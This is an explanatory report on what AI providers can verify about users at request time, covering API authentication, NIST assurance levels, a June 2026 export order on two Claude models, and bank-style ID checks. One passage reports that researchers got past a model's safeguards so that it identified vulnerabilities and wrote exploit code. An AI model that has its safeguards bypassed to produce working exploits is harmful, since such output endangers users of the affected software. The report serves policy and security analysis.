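# Which User Attributes AI Providers Can Verify When a Request Arrives

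## What a provider can see when a request arrives

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run large AI models on their own computers and sell access to them. People use the models through chat applications, and other companies' software uses them through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to a model and get an answer back. Some access rules depend on whether the user is a foreign national (as in the June 2026 order to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's Claude models), a company owned from a particular country, a security professional, or someone with good intentions. An attribute is a fact about a user on which such a rule may depend.

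A provider can check attributes at enrolment and at request time. At enrolment, when a customer opens or upgrades an account, the provider can ask for documents and spend days reviewing them. At request time, when a call reaches the model, the provider has to decide almost at once, using what has just arrived and what it already has on file. The rule applies at request time, because that is when the model either answers or doesn't, but most of the good evidence dates from enrolment.

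### One API call

For example, an engineering firm with forty employees might build an internal assistant on a provider's model. When an employee types a question, the request reaches the provider from the firm's server, not from the employee's laptop.

The firm's server first opens an encrypted connection to the provider. The provider's machine presents a certificate, so the firm knows it has reached the right company. The provider normally gets no certificate from the firm in return. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes in its digital identity glossary that such channels do not by default require the receiving server to authenticate the client. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the prompt but does not identify who wrote it.

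The provider can see the network address that the connection comes from. This address is real in that the provider's replies must reach it, but it belongs to the firm's server, which may be in a rented data centre in another country. The firm can see the employee's own address, but the provider can't.

The provider next sees the headers, which are short labelled lines that precede the content. Anthropic's *API overview* says a request normally needs headers for the key or token, the API version and the content format. Some keys also need a header that names a workspace, which is a subdivision of the customer's account. None of these headers has a field for the individual user. When Anthropic looks up the key, it finds an organisation and usually a workspace, and it returns both identifiers with the answer. OpenAI's *API Overview* describes a similar arrangement. Both companies use bearer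 credentials, which the server accepts from whoever holds them.

The provider also sees the prompt. The user may state in it that they are a nurse or a licensed security tester, but the provider cannot check this from the text alone.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a "safety identifier", a label that the customer supplies for each of its users, ideally by hashing (irreversibly scrambling) an email address or internal user number. OpenAI can then block one troublesome user instead of the whole organisation. However, OpenAI relies on the customer to match each label to the right user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the label without requiring it, and allows a session number instead for visitors who have not logged in. OpenAI also asks customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, since a new account would get a new label.

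An intermediary, a business that passes other people's requests to a model, adds another layer between the user and the provider. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers' models, sends the provider a hashed user identity if its customer supplies one and the provider asks for it. According to OpenRouter's *User tracking*, if a customer doesn't supply one, all of that customer's end users appear to the provider as a single identity. Customers who reach Claude through a cloud platform log in through the cloud company's access system.

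Once the provider has matched the key to an account, it can look up the account's name and contact details, any documents from enrolment, payment details and past requests. OpenAI already restricts access based on past use. It sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk, warns an organisation that repeatedly makes high-risk requests, and cuts off its access to the model if those requests continue, usually after seven days.

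These items differ a good deal in standing.

| What the provider has | What it supports | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Key or token | The sender holds a secret registered to this account | Proved at request time |
| Network address | A machine at this address receives the replies | Proved at request time |
| Per-user label | The customer attributes these requests to one user | Asserted at request time, by the customer |
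| Name and employer on the account | The applicant stated this, or a document showed it | Asserted at enrolment, sometimes checked then |
| Payment details | Somebody with a working card or bank account pays | Asserted earlier; each charge confirms only that the account pays |
| User's country | The address appears to lie there | Inferred |
| Profession or purpose | The prompt and past use fit it | Inferred |

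Only the top two rows rest on something that the provider tests during the call, and neither concerns a person.

### Proofing, authentication, attestation and inference

People use the word "verification" for four different activities. Identity proofing establishes which real person or organisation an applicant is, usually from documents and records. Authentication shows that whoever sends a request holds the key, password or device registered to an account. An attestation is a statement about an attribute by a party in a position to know it, such as a government, bank, phone carrier or employer. This party, called the issuer, usually signs the statement so that others can check it. Inference is the provider's own guess from indirect signs.

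Nationality illustrates the difference between proofing, authentication, attestation, and inference. A provider that examines a passport when the account opens is doing proofing. When the same customer logs in the next day, authentication links them to that earlier finding but adds no new evidence of nationality. A signed statement of citizenship from a government would be an attestation. Guessing nationality from the language of the prompt is a weak inference.

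US government standards are the common benchmark for the first two activities and part of the third. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition, SP 800-63-4, which NIST published in July 2025 to replace SP 800-63-3. It grades three functions separately, with three levels for each.

Identity assurance levels (IALs) grade how rigorously someone's identity has been checked. Below the first level, NIST recognises "no identity proofing", where nobody links the applicant to a real person. At IAL1, the checker validates the applicant's core details against authoritative or credible sources and takes steps to confirm that they belong to the applicant, mainly to limit automated mass enrolment and invented identities. IAL2 requires more evidence and stricter checks that it belongs to the applicant. IAL3 also requires an on-site session with a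 trained agent and at least one biometric characteristic, such as a fingerprint.

NIST's authentication assurance levels (AALs) grade how secure a login is. AAL1 requires one factor, such as a password, and AAL2 requires two distinct factors. AAL3 also requires two factors, and the login must resist phishing (fake sites that capture a login) and use a cryptographic key that cannot be exported from its device.

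Federation assurance levels (FAL) apply when one organisation checks the user and passes the result to another in a signed statement, which NIST calls an assertion. This is the closest equivalent to attestation in the guidelines. In NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management*, FAL1 protects against forged assertions, FAL2 adds protection against an attacker who inserts an assertion into someone else's login, and FAL3 adds protection against a compromise of the organisation that issues the assertions.

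A service may choose a different level for each function. If it combines AAL3 with no identity proofing, it can be very confident that the same person has returned, but it won't know who that person is. A careful passport check followed by a weak login is more dangerous for an access rule, because the thorough identity record can give the service false confidence about who is logging in.

NIST's guidelines fit AI services only loosely. They use "person" to mean a natural person, so an identity assurance level (IAL) does not grade what a provider knows about who owns a company. NIST also states that the guidelines do not explicitly address machine-to-machine authentication or access to APIs on behalf of people, which together make up most of the traffic to AI services. An ordinary API key therefore has no official level. By analogy, it would rank near the bottom, since it is a single secret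 that anyone can copy.

### Why a check at enrolment does not settle who is using the account

The binding is the link between a verified attribute and the person or machine sending the current request. For API access, it is often the weakest part of the arrangement. The example of the engineering firm shows why, even though no one there did anything wrong.

Suppose that the firm's finance director opened the account and showed the provider a passport. An engineer put the key on the server behind the assistant, which all forty employees now use. Six of them are foreign nationals. The provider sees the same organisation, address and key for every request. The passport check was sound, but it identifies only the director, one of forty possible senders. If the firm sends safety identifiers, the provider can tell the forty users' requests apart, but it still has to ask the firm which six users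 are foreign nationals.

Even a strong login can't confirm that the account holder is the person making the request. NIST designed its authentication levels to protect against stolen credentials, and explicitly not against users who share them willingly, which few technical controls can detect. An employee can log in with the best hardware key available and then let a colleague use the computer.

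The guidelines also do not give binding its own scale. In *On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance*, Sakimura (2025) criticised the new edition for this because it lets a user attach a stronger authenticator to an account during a weakly authenticated session. An intruder who got past the weak login could therefore attach their own strong authenticator, and a later login at a high level would be evidence about the intruder's device.

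Staff departures also matter more for some types of key than others, according to Anthropic's *Authentication*. A personal key acts as a particular user and stops working when that user loses access to the organisation. A service-account key acts as a software identity that the organisation manages. The older workspace key, which Anthropic's table lists as acting as "No one", keeps working after its creator leaves, until it expires or someone disables it. Customers can set a key to expire after as little as three hours, or to never expire if their organisation hasn't set a maximum lifetime.

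Once an API key is stolen, it no longer shows that a request comes from the customer it was issued to. In March 2026 attackers stole a key from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. Every request they sent authenticated correctly. METR (2026) explained that its staff were used to very large and irregular volumes of requests, and that no spending limit stopped the attackers because the model developer had provided the credits for free. OpenAI can make a revoked key stop working within seconds, but someone has to notice the theft first.

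Leaked credentials often go unnoticed or unrevoked. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that, of the credentials the security company had found exposed and working in 2022, more than 64% still worked when it retested them in January 2026. That figure is not specific to AI. According to SC Media, GitGuardian also counted 1,275,105 AI-related secrets leaked in 2025, though secrets for supporting tools were five times more likely to leak than those for core services such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The count doesn't measure how often leaked secrets are misused.

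Attackers can start using stolen credentials within hours. The maintainers of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many AI developers use, accidentally published a key in May 2026, then removed the file but did not revoke the key. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reported that in October an attacker used the key to take control of the project's code and spread a version that collected users' credentials. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen cloud logins to see which AI models they gave access to. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for model credentials, and Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reported that some victims faced more than $100,000 of fraudulent charges in a day. Account holders also resell access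 on a large scale, which leaves no victim to complain.

Software agents also weaken the link between a request and a person. An agent working overnight on an employee's instructions may send thousands of requests without the employee sending any of them directly. Anthropic accepts short-lived signed tokens from cloud platforms in place of fixed keys, which gives a thief less time to use a stolen credential, but these tokens identify running software rather than a person. Anthropic's App Attest option, built on an Apple service, shows that a request comes from a genuine, unmodified copy of a registered app, but not who is using the phone. Anyone writing a rule about "users" has to specify whether the word means the person who gave the instruction, the firm that runs the agent, or both.

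### False results and five questions

Any check makes two kinds of error. False acceptance admits someone the rule excludes, and false rejection refuses someone it allows. When the excluded group is small, even a fairly accurate check can refuse mostly eligible people. Suppose a million people apply, the rule excludes 1% of them, and the check wrongly admits 5% of the excluded and wrongly refuses 2% of the rest. It correctly refuses 9,500 people and wrongly admits 500. It also wrongly refuses 19,800 people, about two thirds of all those it refuses.

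Actual rates of false rejection and false acceptance are hard to find. NIST recommends that services track the share of users who fail identity proofing, adjusted for attempts that look fraudulent, and the share who give up partway. Together these give a rough estimate of false rejection. The closest measure of false acceptance is confirmed fraud, which leaves out undetected fraud.

Whatever the technology, the worth of a check to a provider turns on five questions.

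1. Who vouches for the attribute? It may be the user, the user's employer, an outside issuer, or nobody beyond the provider's own guess.
2. How is the attribute bound to this request? A passport on file and a key in forty hands are both genuine, and the connection between them may still be missing.
3. How old is the evidence? A date of birth does not change, but a job can end tomorrow and a network address can change within the hour.
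4. What does a false result cost to obtain? Spoofing means making a check return a false attribute, by forgery, a borrowed identity or a disguised connection. A false sentence in a prompt is free. Deceiving a trained agent who examines the applicant in person is not.
5. What must honest users reveal? BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, points out that some people use AI as a therapist or close friend, so that tying a verified name to their conversations could expose a great deal. A check can sometimes ask for less: NIST's glossary gives the example of a statement that someone is "older than 18" in place of a birthday.

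## The June 2026 order to bar foreign nationals from two Claude models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, particularly in cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. On June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

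### From the release to the return of the models

The order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's central sentence, which required a licence before Anthropic exported either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The order also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. By midnight both models were off, though Anthropic's other models stayed available.

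The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and argued that other public models could find the same flaws. Lutnick's stated worry was that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

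Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, which dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the original order. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and on July 1 Anthropic reopened Fable 5 worldwide with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique.

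On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said only that it had to disable the models for all customers "to ensure compliance". Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) remarks in passing that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. But the stated reason fits what a provider can see when a request arrives, since no header contains the user's nationality. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that Anthropic did not ask for it at sign-up either.

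The penalties also favored turning the models off. Anthropic risked prosecution if it let through a single foreign national, while refusing every American would lose it revenue and goodwill but break no order. Turning the models off reduced false acceptances to zero but rejected every eligible user. It is hard to see what else a cautious company could have done that evening, but with several months' notice, Anthropic might have been able to sort its users by nationality.

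### What the order required

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which set out when a company needs a licence to send goods, software or technology abroad. BIS usually extends these controls by publishing a rule, but it can move faster by telling one company in an "is informed" letter that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement binds that company at once, without public notice or comment. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) notes that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

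Under the regulation that Lutnick cited, the Bureau of Industry and Security may send such a letter when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will be put to military-intelligence use in certain countries. He also relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The law firm Mayer Brown's note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for its concern, but finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

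Lutnick feared a few intelligence services, whose members do not identify themselves when they open an account. The letter used foreign status as a stand-in for membership in those services, so it covered far more people than he feared, including, for example, a nurse in Toronto or a schoolteacher in Seoul. BIS did not send the letter to other departments for review. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that this was unnecessary.

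The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States has exported it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even if nothing crosses a border. For example, an American laboratory that shows a controlled chip design to a visiting Indian engineer has exported it to India under this rule.

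In ordinary deemed-export cases, a company needs a licence to share technology with a foreign person only if it would need one to send the same technology to that person's country. Documents don't always show which country that is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs* gives the example of an Indian citizen with permanent residence in the United Kingdom, whom a company should treat as British for this purpose. If someone's status is unclear, BIS looks at their family, professional, financial and employment ties. The June order applied to every foreign country alike, so Anthropic needed to establish only whether a user was a foreign national, but it had to do so for every user.

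The regulations published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) define a foreign person as any natural person who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident, or a "protected individual" under immigration law. BIS describes protected individuals as including refugees and people who have received asylum. The underlying statute, the U.S. Code's *§ 4801. Definitions*, uses the same test for individuals. Press and legal summaries of the order often mention citizens and permanent residents but omit protected individuals, so a check based on those summaries would wrongly exclude refugees.

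The regulations also treat "foreign national" as a synonym for "foreign person". Most people would call a Mexican citizen with a green card (the document that proves permanent residence) a foreign national, but she is not one under this definition. The attribute in the order was therefore US immigration status, although nearly everyone, including Anthropic, called it nationality. For export controls, the statute's term "United States person" includes anyone in the United States, so a Brazilian studying in Boston is both a United States person and a foreign person.

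A company is not a foreign person if it is incorporated in the United States or organised to do business there. A US subsidiary of a foreign group would meet this test, but its foreign employees would still be foreign persons.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

All of this assumes that Anthropic exports something when it answers a prompt. Commerce had never taken that position on remote access to a model, and most lawyers who wrote about the order doubted it.

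Their argument depends on the meaning of "release". Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a company releases technology when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that "reveals" the technology or source code, or receives it in a spoken or written exchange. A Claude user exchanges text with the model but never sees its weights (the billions of numbers that make it up), architecture or code. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, also cites BIS's 2016 explanation that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an exchange of prompts and answers as a release.

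BIS's advice to cloud companies also supports the critics. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) advised in a January letter that companies renting out computing power need not find out their customers' nationality, because they supply a service and do not send customers any software or technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to customers who run a program on the seller's server without downloading it. Mayer Brown reports that industry has relied widely on these opinions, which were still on BIS's website in June 2026. So for seventeen years American cloud companies had little reason under export law to ask users about nationality.

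Critics also mention the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026. The bill would let BIS control remote access to controlled technology, and Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both infer that BIS did not already have that power. This is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle doubt about whether a power exists.

Commerce did not answer Reuters' questions about its authority, and the strongest argument for that authority comes from outsiders. Rozenshtein distinguishes the model's weights from its answers. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary for developing, producing or using a controlled item. If BIS controls software for cyberattacks, working instructions for building such software could count as technology, and a model that sends them to a foreign user has plainly released them. A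 ban on all foreign access would then be a precaution, justified if Anthropic's filters could not reliably block such answers.

The cloud opinions also conflict less with this argument than their usual summary suggests. The 2009 letter was about customers who ran their own programs on rented machines, whereas a language model supplies knowledge that the customer may not have. In the 2014 opinion, BIS found no export of software but acknowledged, without explanation, that "there may be export of technology in this context".

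The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter controlled the models themselves. The letter mentioned no class of answers and no controlled item that the answers might help someone build. Answers that nobody has yet requested also look like the potential access that BIS had excluded. The essay expects Commerce to argue from distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of this. If enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, access might amount to a slow release of the model. The essay replies with an analogy to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can sometimes work back from object code to the source, but the deemed-export rule expressly excludes it. The reply is good but not decisive, because BIS wrote the exception for object code into the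 rule and has written nothing similar for model output.

Under the existing text, the critics seem to have the better case about ordinary users. The government's argument that some answers are dangerous is serious, but it would support a narrower order than the one Lutnick sent. Even under a narrower order, Anthropic would have to know which users were foreign persons to withhold certain answers from them.

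No court settled the matter while the order stood. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had lost access to Fable 5, sued on June 23 (The Next Web, 2026). Legion had developers working from Canada and, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model hosted in the cloud. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week after the suit was filed, but BIS has not given up its reading of the export rules. Kessler told the House committee in July that AI companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

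### Four users

Suppose the order came back into force and Anthropic had to apply it to four people. One is a US citizen on holiday in Berlin. Another is an Indian citizen who lives in Ohio as a lawful permanent resident. The third is a German engineer in San Francisco on a work visa, who uses the model through her employer's API key. The last is a Brazilian student in Boston with an American bank card and an American phone number. Under the definition of a foreign person, Anthropic may serve the tourist and the Ohio resident and must refuse the engineer and the student.

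The tourist may not be eligible under the literal wording of Lutnick's letter, which required a licence for exports to foreign persons and also for exports "to any destination worldwide". If replies can be exports, a reply sent to Berlin is one, regardless of who reads it there. Anthropic described the order as a bar on foreign nationals, and on that reading she is eligible. The table uses Anthropic's reading and shows what five common signals would indicate about each person.

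| Signal | US citizen in Berlin | Permanent resident in Ohio | Engineer on a work visa | Foreign student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Network address | Germany: wrong | US: right | Employer's server, probably in the US: wrong | US: wrong |
| Payment card | US: right | US: right | Employer's US card: wrong | US: wrong |
| Phone number | US: right | US: right | None, or the account owner's: no help | US: wrong |
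| Driving licence | US state: right | Ohio: right | California, if anyone asks her for it: wrong | US state: wrong |
| Passport | US: right | India: wrong | Germany: right, if anyone asks her for it | Brazil: right |

The network address is the least reliable signal. It is evidence of where a machine is, and it correctly classifies only the Ohio resident, because she lives in the country where she has the right to use the model. It is also the easiest signal to falsify, since anyone can rent a service that routes a connection through an American address.

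The card, phone number and driving licence give nearly identical results, because all three are signs of an ordinary life in the United States. American banks open accounts for foreign students, phone companies sell them numbers, and states license them to drive. Requiring several signals to agree does not help a provider in the student's case, because his address, card, phone and licence all agree and are all misleading for the same reason. A better fraud detector would not help either, because he has forged nothing.

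A passport, by contrast, is direct evidence of citizenship. A passport check would correctly exclude the student, but it would also exclude the Ohio resident, who has an Indian passport and whose right to use the model comes from her green card. Checking a driving licence that marked her as a non-citizen would wrongly exclude her too. To admit her, Anthropic would have to accept green cards, and it would need to accept other documents for refugees and people with asylum. It would also need some way to admit US citizens who have never held a passport. An accurate check would therefore have to accept several kinds of document, each of which the checker must recognise and a forger may imitate.

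With such a list, Anthropic could probably classify the tourist, the Ohio resident and the student correctly when they opened their accounts, unless they used forged or borrowed papers. It would have to repeat the check from time to time because immigration status changes. For example, the student may receive a green card next year.

The engineer would remain a problem because, like the staff of the forty-person engineering firm, she shares her employer's key with many other people. If the colleague who opened the account is American, every signal could be authentic and the result would still be wrong for her. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that customers might need to control access by foreign employees and contractors to every internal tool, automated agent or system that passes requests to a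 restricted model. In practice, the employer would have to identify which users are foreign nationals, and Anthropic would have to trust its word.

R Street gives the related example of a foreign-born engineer in a San Francisco office, whom no geographical filter could exclude. The example is slightly inaccurate about the law, since a foreign-born engineer who has become a citizen is not a foreign person. R Street also observes that nothing in the order stopped an American from asking the model a question and forwarding the answer to someone abroad. Even a perfect check of the user would not prevent this.

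### What an employer knows about its own staff

The order included Anthropic's foreign employees, whose status the company was much better placed to check. Employers in the United States must examine documents showing that each new recruit may work there, and the recruit declares whether they are a citizen, a permanent resident or someone with another kind of permission. For some work visas, the employer must petition the government. *Deemed Export*, a page from the research organisation New Mexico Consortium, connects the petition form to a certification about deemed exports. BIS has long expected employers to handle this. When asked how a company could get details of a worker's status when employment rules restrict what it may ask, the bureau answered that they normally come from a CV or company background checks.

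Requests made inside a company are also more reliably linked to a particular person. Each employee has a personal login, often on a computer the company manages, and a manager who would notice if a stranger were using the account. Employees can still share logins, but the company can forbid this and dismiss people who do it.

The law also fits staff better than customers. Some employees work directly with model weights, which both the Harvard essay and Rozenshtein describe as the most natural target of an export control. BIS made a similar distinction for cloud companies in a 2011 opinion. According to DeButts's (2014) summary, a cloud company's foreign technicians could maintain servers without receiving a deemed export of the customers' files, but the rules still covered their access to other controlled technology.

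So the order was easiest to carry out, and legally soundest, when applied to the people whose exclusion might do the most harm. Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights could keep out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the weakness that worried the government. The June 26 letter exempted those researchers.

### Whether Anthropic should have held the data

*The Off Switch* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, argues that the order's effects would have been "dramatically smaller" if Anthropic had collected nationality information from its users, and that the company's privacy-minded design left it with "no surgical option". The commentary denies that there was a written order, although Bloomberg and Reuters both saw the letter. Its argument doesn't depend on that point and is partly right. If Anthropic had held good records of individual subscribers' immigration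 status, it could have kept Fable 5 running for many Americans.

The first difficulty is that a provider has to ask every user for this information, not only those whom a future order will exclude. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If one in twenty users in the United States were a foreign person, the company would have to check the documents of nineteen eligible users for each one it excluded, and keep the results current in case an order came. Answering would also put some users at real risk. Someone with an expired visa or a pending asylum claim has good reason not to tell a technology company about it.

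A cheaper version would let users tick a box. But users could easily give a false answer, and Anthropic could hardly have relied on their answers when it faced possible criminal penalties. Under the regulations, knowing a fact includes being aware of a high probability that it is true. A company may have that awareness if it receives millions of identical answers and has reason to think that some are false.

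The records would also have helped less than the argument implies. They would have done nothing for users abroad, including Legion's developers in Canada, because the order deliberately excluded them. For business accounts, Anthropic would have known the immigration status only of the person who signed up, so the German engineer's requests would have looked the same as before. To identify them, Anthropic would have needed each business customer to record and share its workers' immigration status. For a company that often faces such orders, that burden might be justified for a few sensitive products. It is harder to justify for a general-purpose assistant when such an order is only a possibility and this one lasted eighteen days.

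On June 22, ten days after the order, PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to require a government-issued document, and sometimes a selfie, from some consumer users. Anthropic said the checks were meant to prevent abuse, enforce its usage rules and meet legal obligations. Persona, an outside verification company, holds the images, and Anthropic can consult them when it needs to, for instance in an appeal. Anthropic promised to use the data only to confirm identity and not to train models.

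Anthropic's stated aims for the checks do not mention screening by nationality, though the timing could suggest that it was preparing to do so. The phrase "legal obligations" is broad enough to include an export order, and a passport shows its holder's citizenship. However, Anthropic planned the checks for particular situations rather than for every user, so they would be useless for enforcing a rule like Lutnick's. Fable 5 returned on July 1 for users of every nationality, so there was no longer a bar on foreign nationals to enforce.

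## Government ID and selfie checks in banking and AI

Banks had to identify customers remotely long before AI companies did. They use know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which are legally required checks of a customer's identity and risk. Anthropic and OpenAI now use a similar procedure for some users, who photograph an ID and take a live selfie, which software then compares.

### What a bank must learn about a customer

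Under federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, a US bank must obtain a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account. A US person must give a taxpayer number, while anyone else may give either a taxpayer number or the number of a passport or similar document. Because both groups can use a taxpayer number, a bank can satisfy this rule without learning whether the customer is a citizen.

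The bank must then check the customer's information against documents or other records, such as credit files. The FDIC (2024), which insures US bank deposits, tells its examiners to look for procedures that give the bank a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity, as far as is reasonable and practicable. This standard is much less strict than the one Anthropic faced in June 2026. A bank that followed sound procedures but accepted a good forgery has not necessarily broken the rule.

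### From the document to the face

A customer who applies on a phone usually starts by photographing an identity document. Software compares the layout, fonts and visible security features with a template, and checks that the printed details match those in the barcode or machine-readable lines. A passport's machine-readable lines include check digits. To check the passport number, the software converts any letters to numbers, multiplies the characters' values by 7, 3 and 1 in rotation, adds the results and takes the remainder after dividing by ten. If the remainder differs from the printed digit, the camera has misread the number or someone has altered it without updating the check digit. A forger can calculate the correct digit, so a match shows only that the document is internally consistent.

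A passport's chip gives much better evidence. It stores the holder's name, nationality, date of birth, document number and photograph, along with a list of hashes, one for each block of data. The issuing government signs this list. A phone held against the passport can read the chip after unlocking it with details from the photo page. Software then recomputes the hashes, compares them with the signed list, and checks the signature against the government's public certificate. Changing one letter of the name would change the hash of the block containing it, and a forger could not sign a new list without the government's private key.

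The signature proves that a government issued that data, but a copied chip would carry the same valid signature. Many passports therefore also hold a secret key that never leaves the chip. The reader sends a random number for the chip to sign, and a copy without the key fails this test. The chip in a stolen passport still passes both tests. Ordinary US driving licences have no comparable chip, so a company that accepts them has to rely on the photograph.

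The selfie is meant to connect the document to the applicant. In a liveness check, the app may ask the person to turn their head or flash colours on the screen while software checks for signs of a printed photograph, a replayed video or a mask. Passing is evidence that a live person was at the camera, but it doesn't provide the certainty of a digital signature because it depends on software's classification of an image.

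Face matching then converts the selfie and the document photograph into lists of numbers and measures how close they are. The company sets the threshold for a match, and a stricter threshold rejects more rightful holders but accepts fewer lookalikes. A match means that the applicant at enrolment was probably the person in the document photograph.

Finally, the bank compares the customer's name and date of birth with government lists of people it may not serve. FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance*, from the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, warns banks that properly identifying customers does not by itself meet their duties under sanctions rules. Many people share a name, so staff have to investigate possible matches. Finding no match is not evidence of the customer's nationality. If the applicant used someone else's identity, the bank has screened that other person instead of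 the applicant.

### Which documents show citizenship

Few of the documents that Americans commonly carry establish citizenship. A US passport and a certificate of naturalisation do. A birth certificate also does for most people born in the country, but it has no photograph to compare with a selfie. *Trump Administration Drafting Order to Require Citizenship Proof for US Bank Accounts*, from the investment migration trade site IMI Daily, points out that a REAL ID does not establish citizenship. Lawfully present foreigners can get this federally approved form of driving licence, which Americans show at airports.

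A foreign passport does not prove that its holder is a foreign person. It does not show whether the holder has a green card, which settled the Ohio resident's case, or is also an American citizen. A check that screens out foreign persons would wrongly reject a dual national who submitted their foreign passport.

### How a bank approves a single payment

After a bank has identified a customer, it still needs the customer's approval for later payments. European rules in force since 2019 require "strong customer authentication" for most electronic payments. The customer must use at least two of three types of factor: something they know, something they have, and a physical characteristic. For a remote payment, the approval must also be tied to a specific amount and payee.

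Suppose that Marta, whose bank examined her passport two years ago, buys a coat online for €180.

1. The shop sends her card details, the amount and its own name through the card network to her bank.
2. The bank sends a request to the app on the phone registered to her, which displays "€180" and the name of the shop.
3. Marta approves with her fingerprint, which unlocks a secret key stored on the phone. The phone is one factor and the fingerprint is the other.
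4. The app uses the key to compute a code from the amount, the payee and a value that the bank will accept only once.
5. The bank checks the code against the payment. If someone has changed €180 to €1,800, or substituted another payee, the code no longer fits and the bank refuses.

The bank now has good evidence that somebody with Marta's phone and fingerprint approved this payment. It has learned nothing new about who Marta is, but it didn't need to because the phone is linked to her enrolment record. The weak point is that a swindler can get a valid code by convincing Marta that she is paying a real shop.

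European banks may skip this step for online payments of up to €30 (within a limit on the running total), repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee, and payments they judge to be low-risk. Regulators accepted that, even with money at stake, requiring approval every time would do more harm than it prevented.

### An equivalent for a model request

An AI provider could copy most of this. The provider or the employer would first have to register the user's device to a person whose attribute had been checked. The device would then sign a hash of the prompt together with the name of the model, the account and a one-time number. The provider would refuse the request if the text had changed or the number had been used before. At the engineering firm from the first section, each of the forty employees would send a separate proof along with the shared key, and the provider could tell a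 foreign engineer's request from an American colleague's.

The cryptography is ordinary, but while Marta can read an amount and a shop's name at a glance, a request to a model may include hundreds of pages. Software agents make review even harder because they may send requests while their users are asleep. If people had to approve every request, they would soon stop reading them, and the approvals would prove only that someone had pressed a button.

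Marta guards her phone because a thief would spend her money, so she and the bank want the same thing. But an AI account holder who lends or sells access would approve a stranger's request as readily as their own. Like NIST's login levels, payment-style approval stops thieves but doesn't stop account holders from sharing access willingly.

A looser version might be worthwhile for a few sensitive uses. A verified person could approve an hour's use of a restricted capability from one named machine, and the provider could limit how many requests that approval covers. This would make a stolen key much less useful, and someone renting out access would have to keep approving its use. OpenAI already uses parts of such a system for other purposes. Its *Why Am I Being Asked to Verify My Login?* describes extra confirmation for logins from a new device or an unusual place, and its *How we build safety,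 security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a separate check before its Dots agents act. Neither check tests whether the user belongs to a permitted class.

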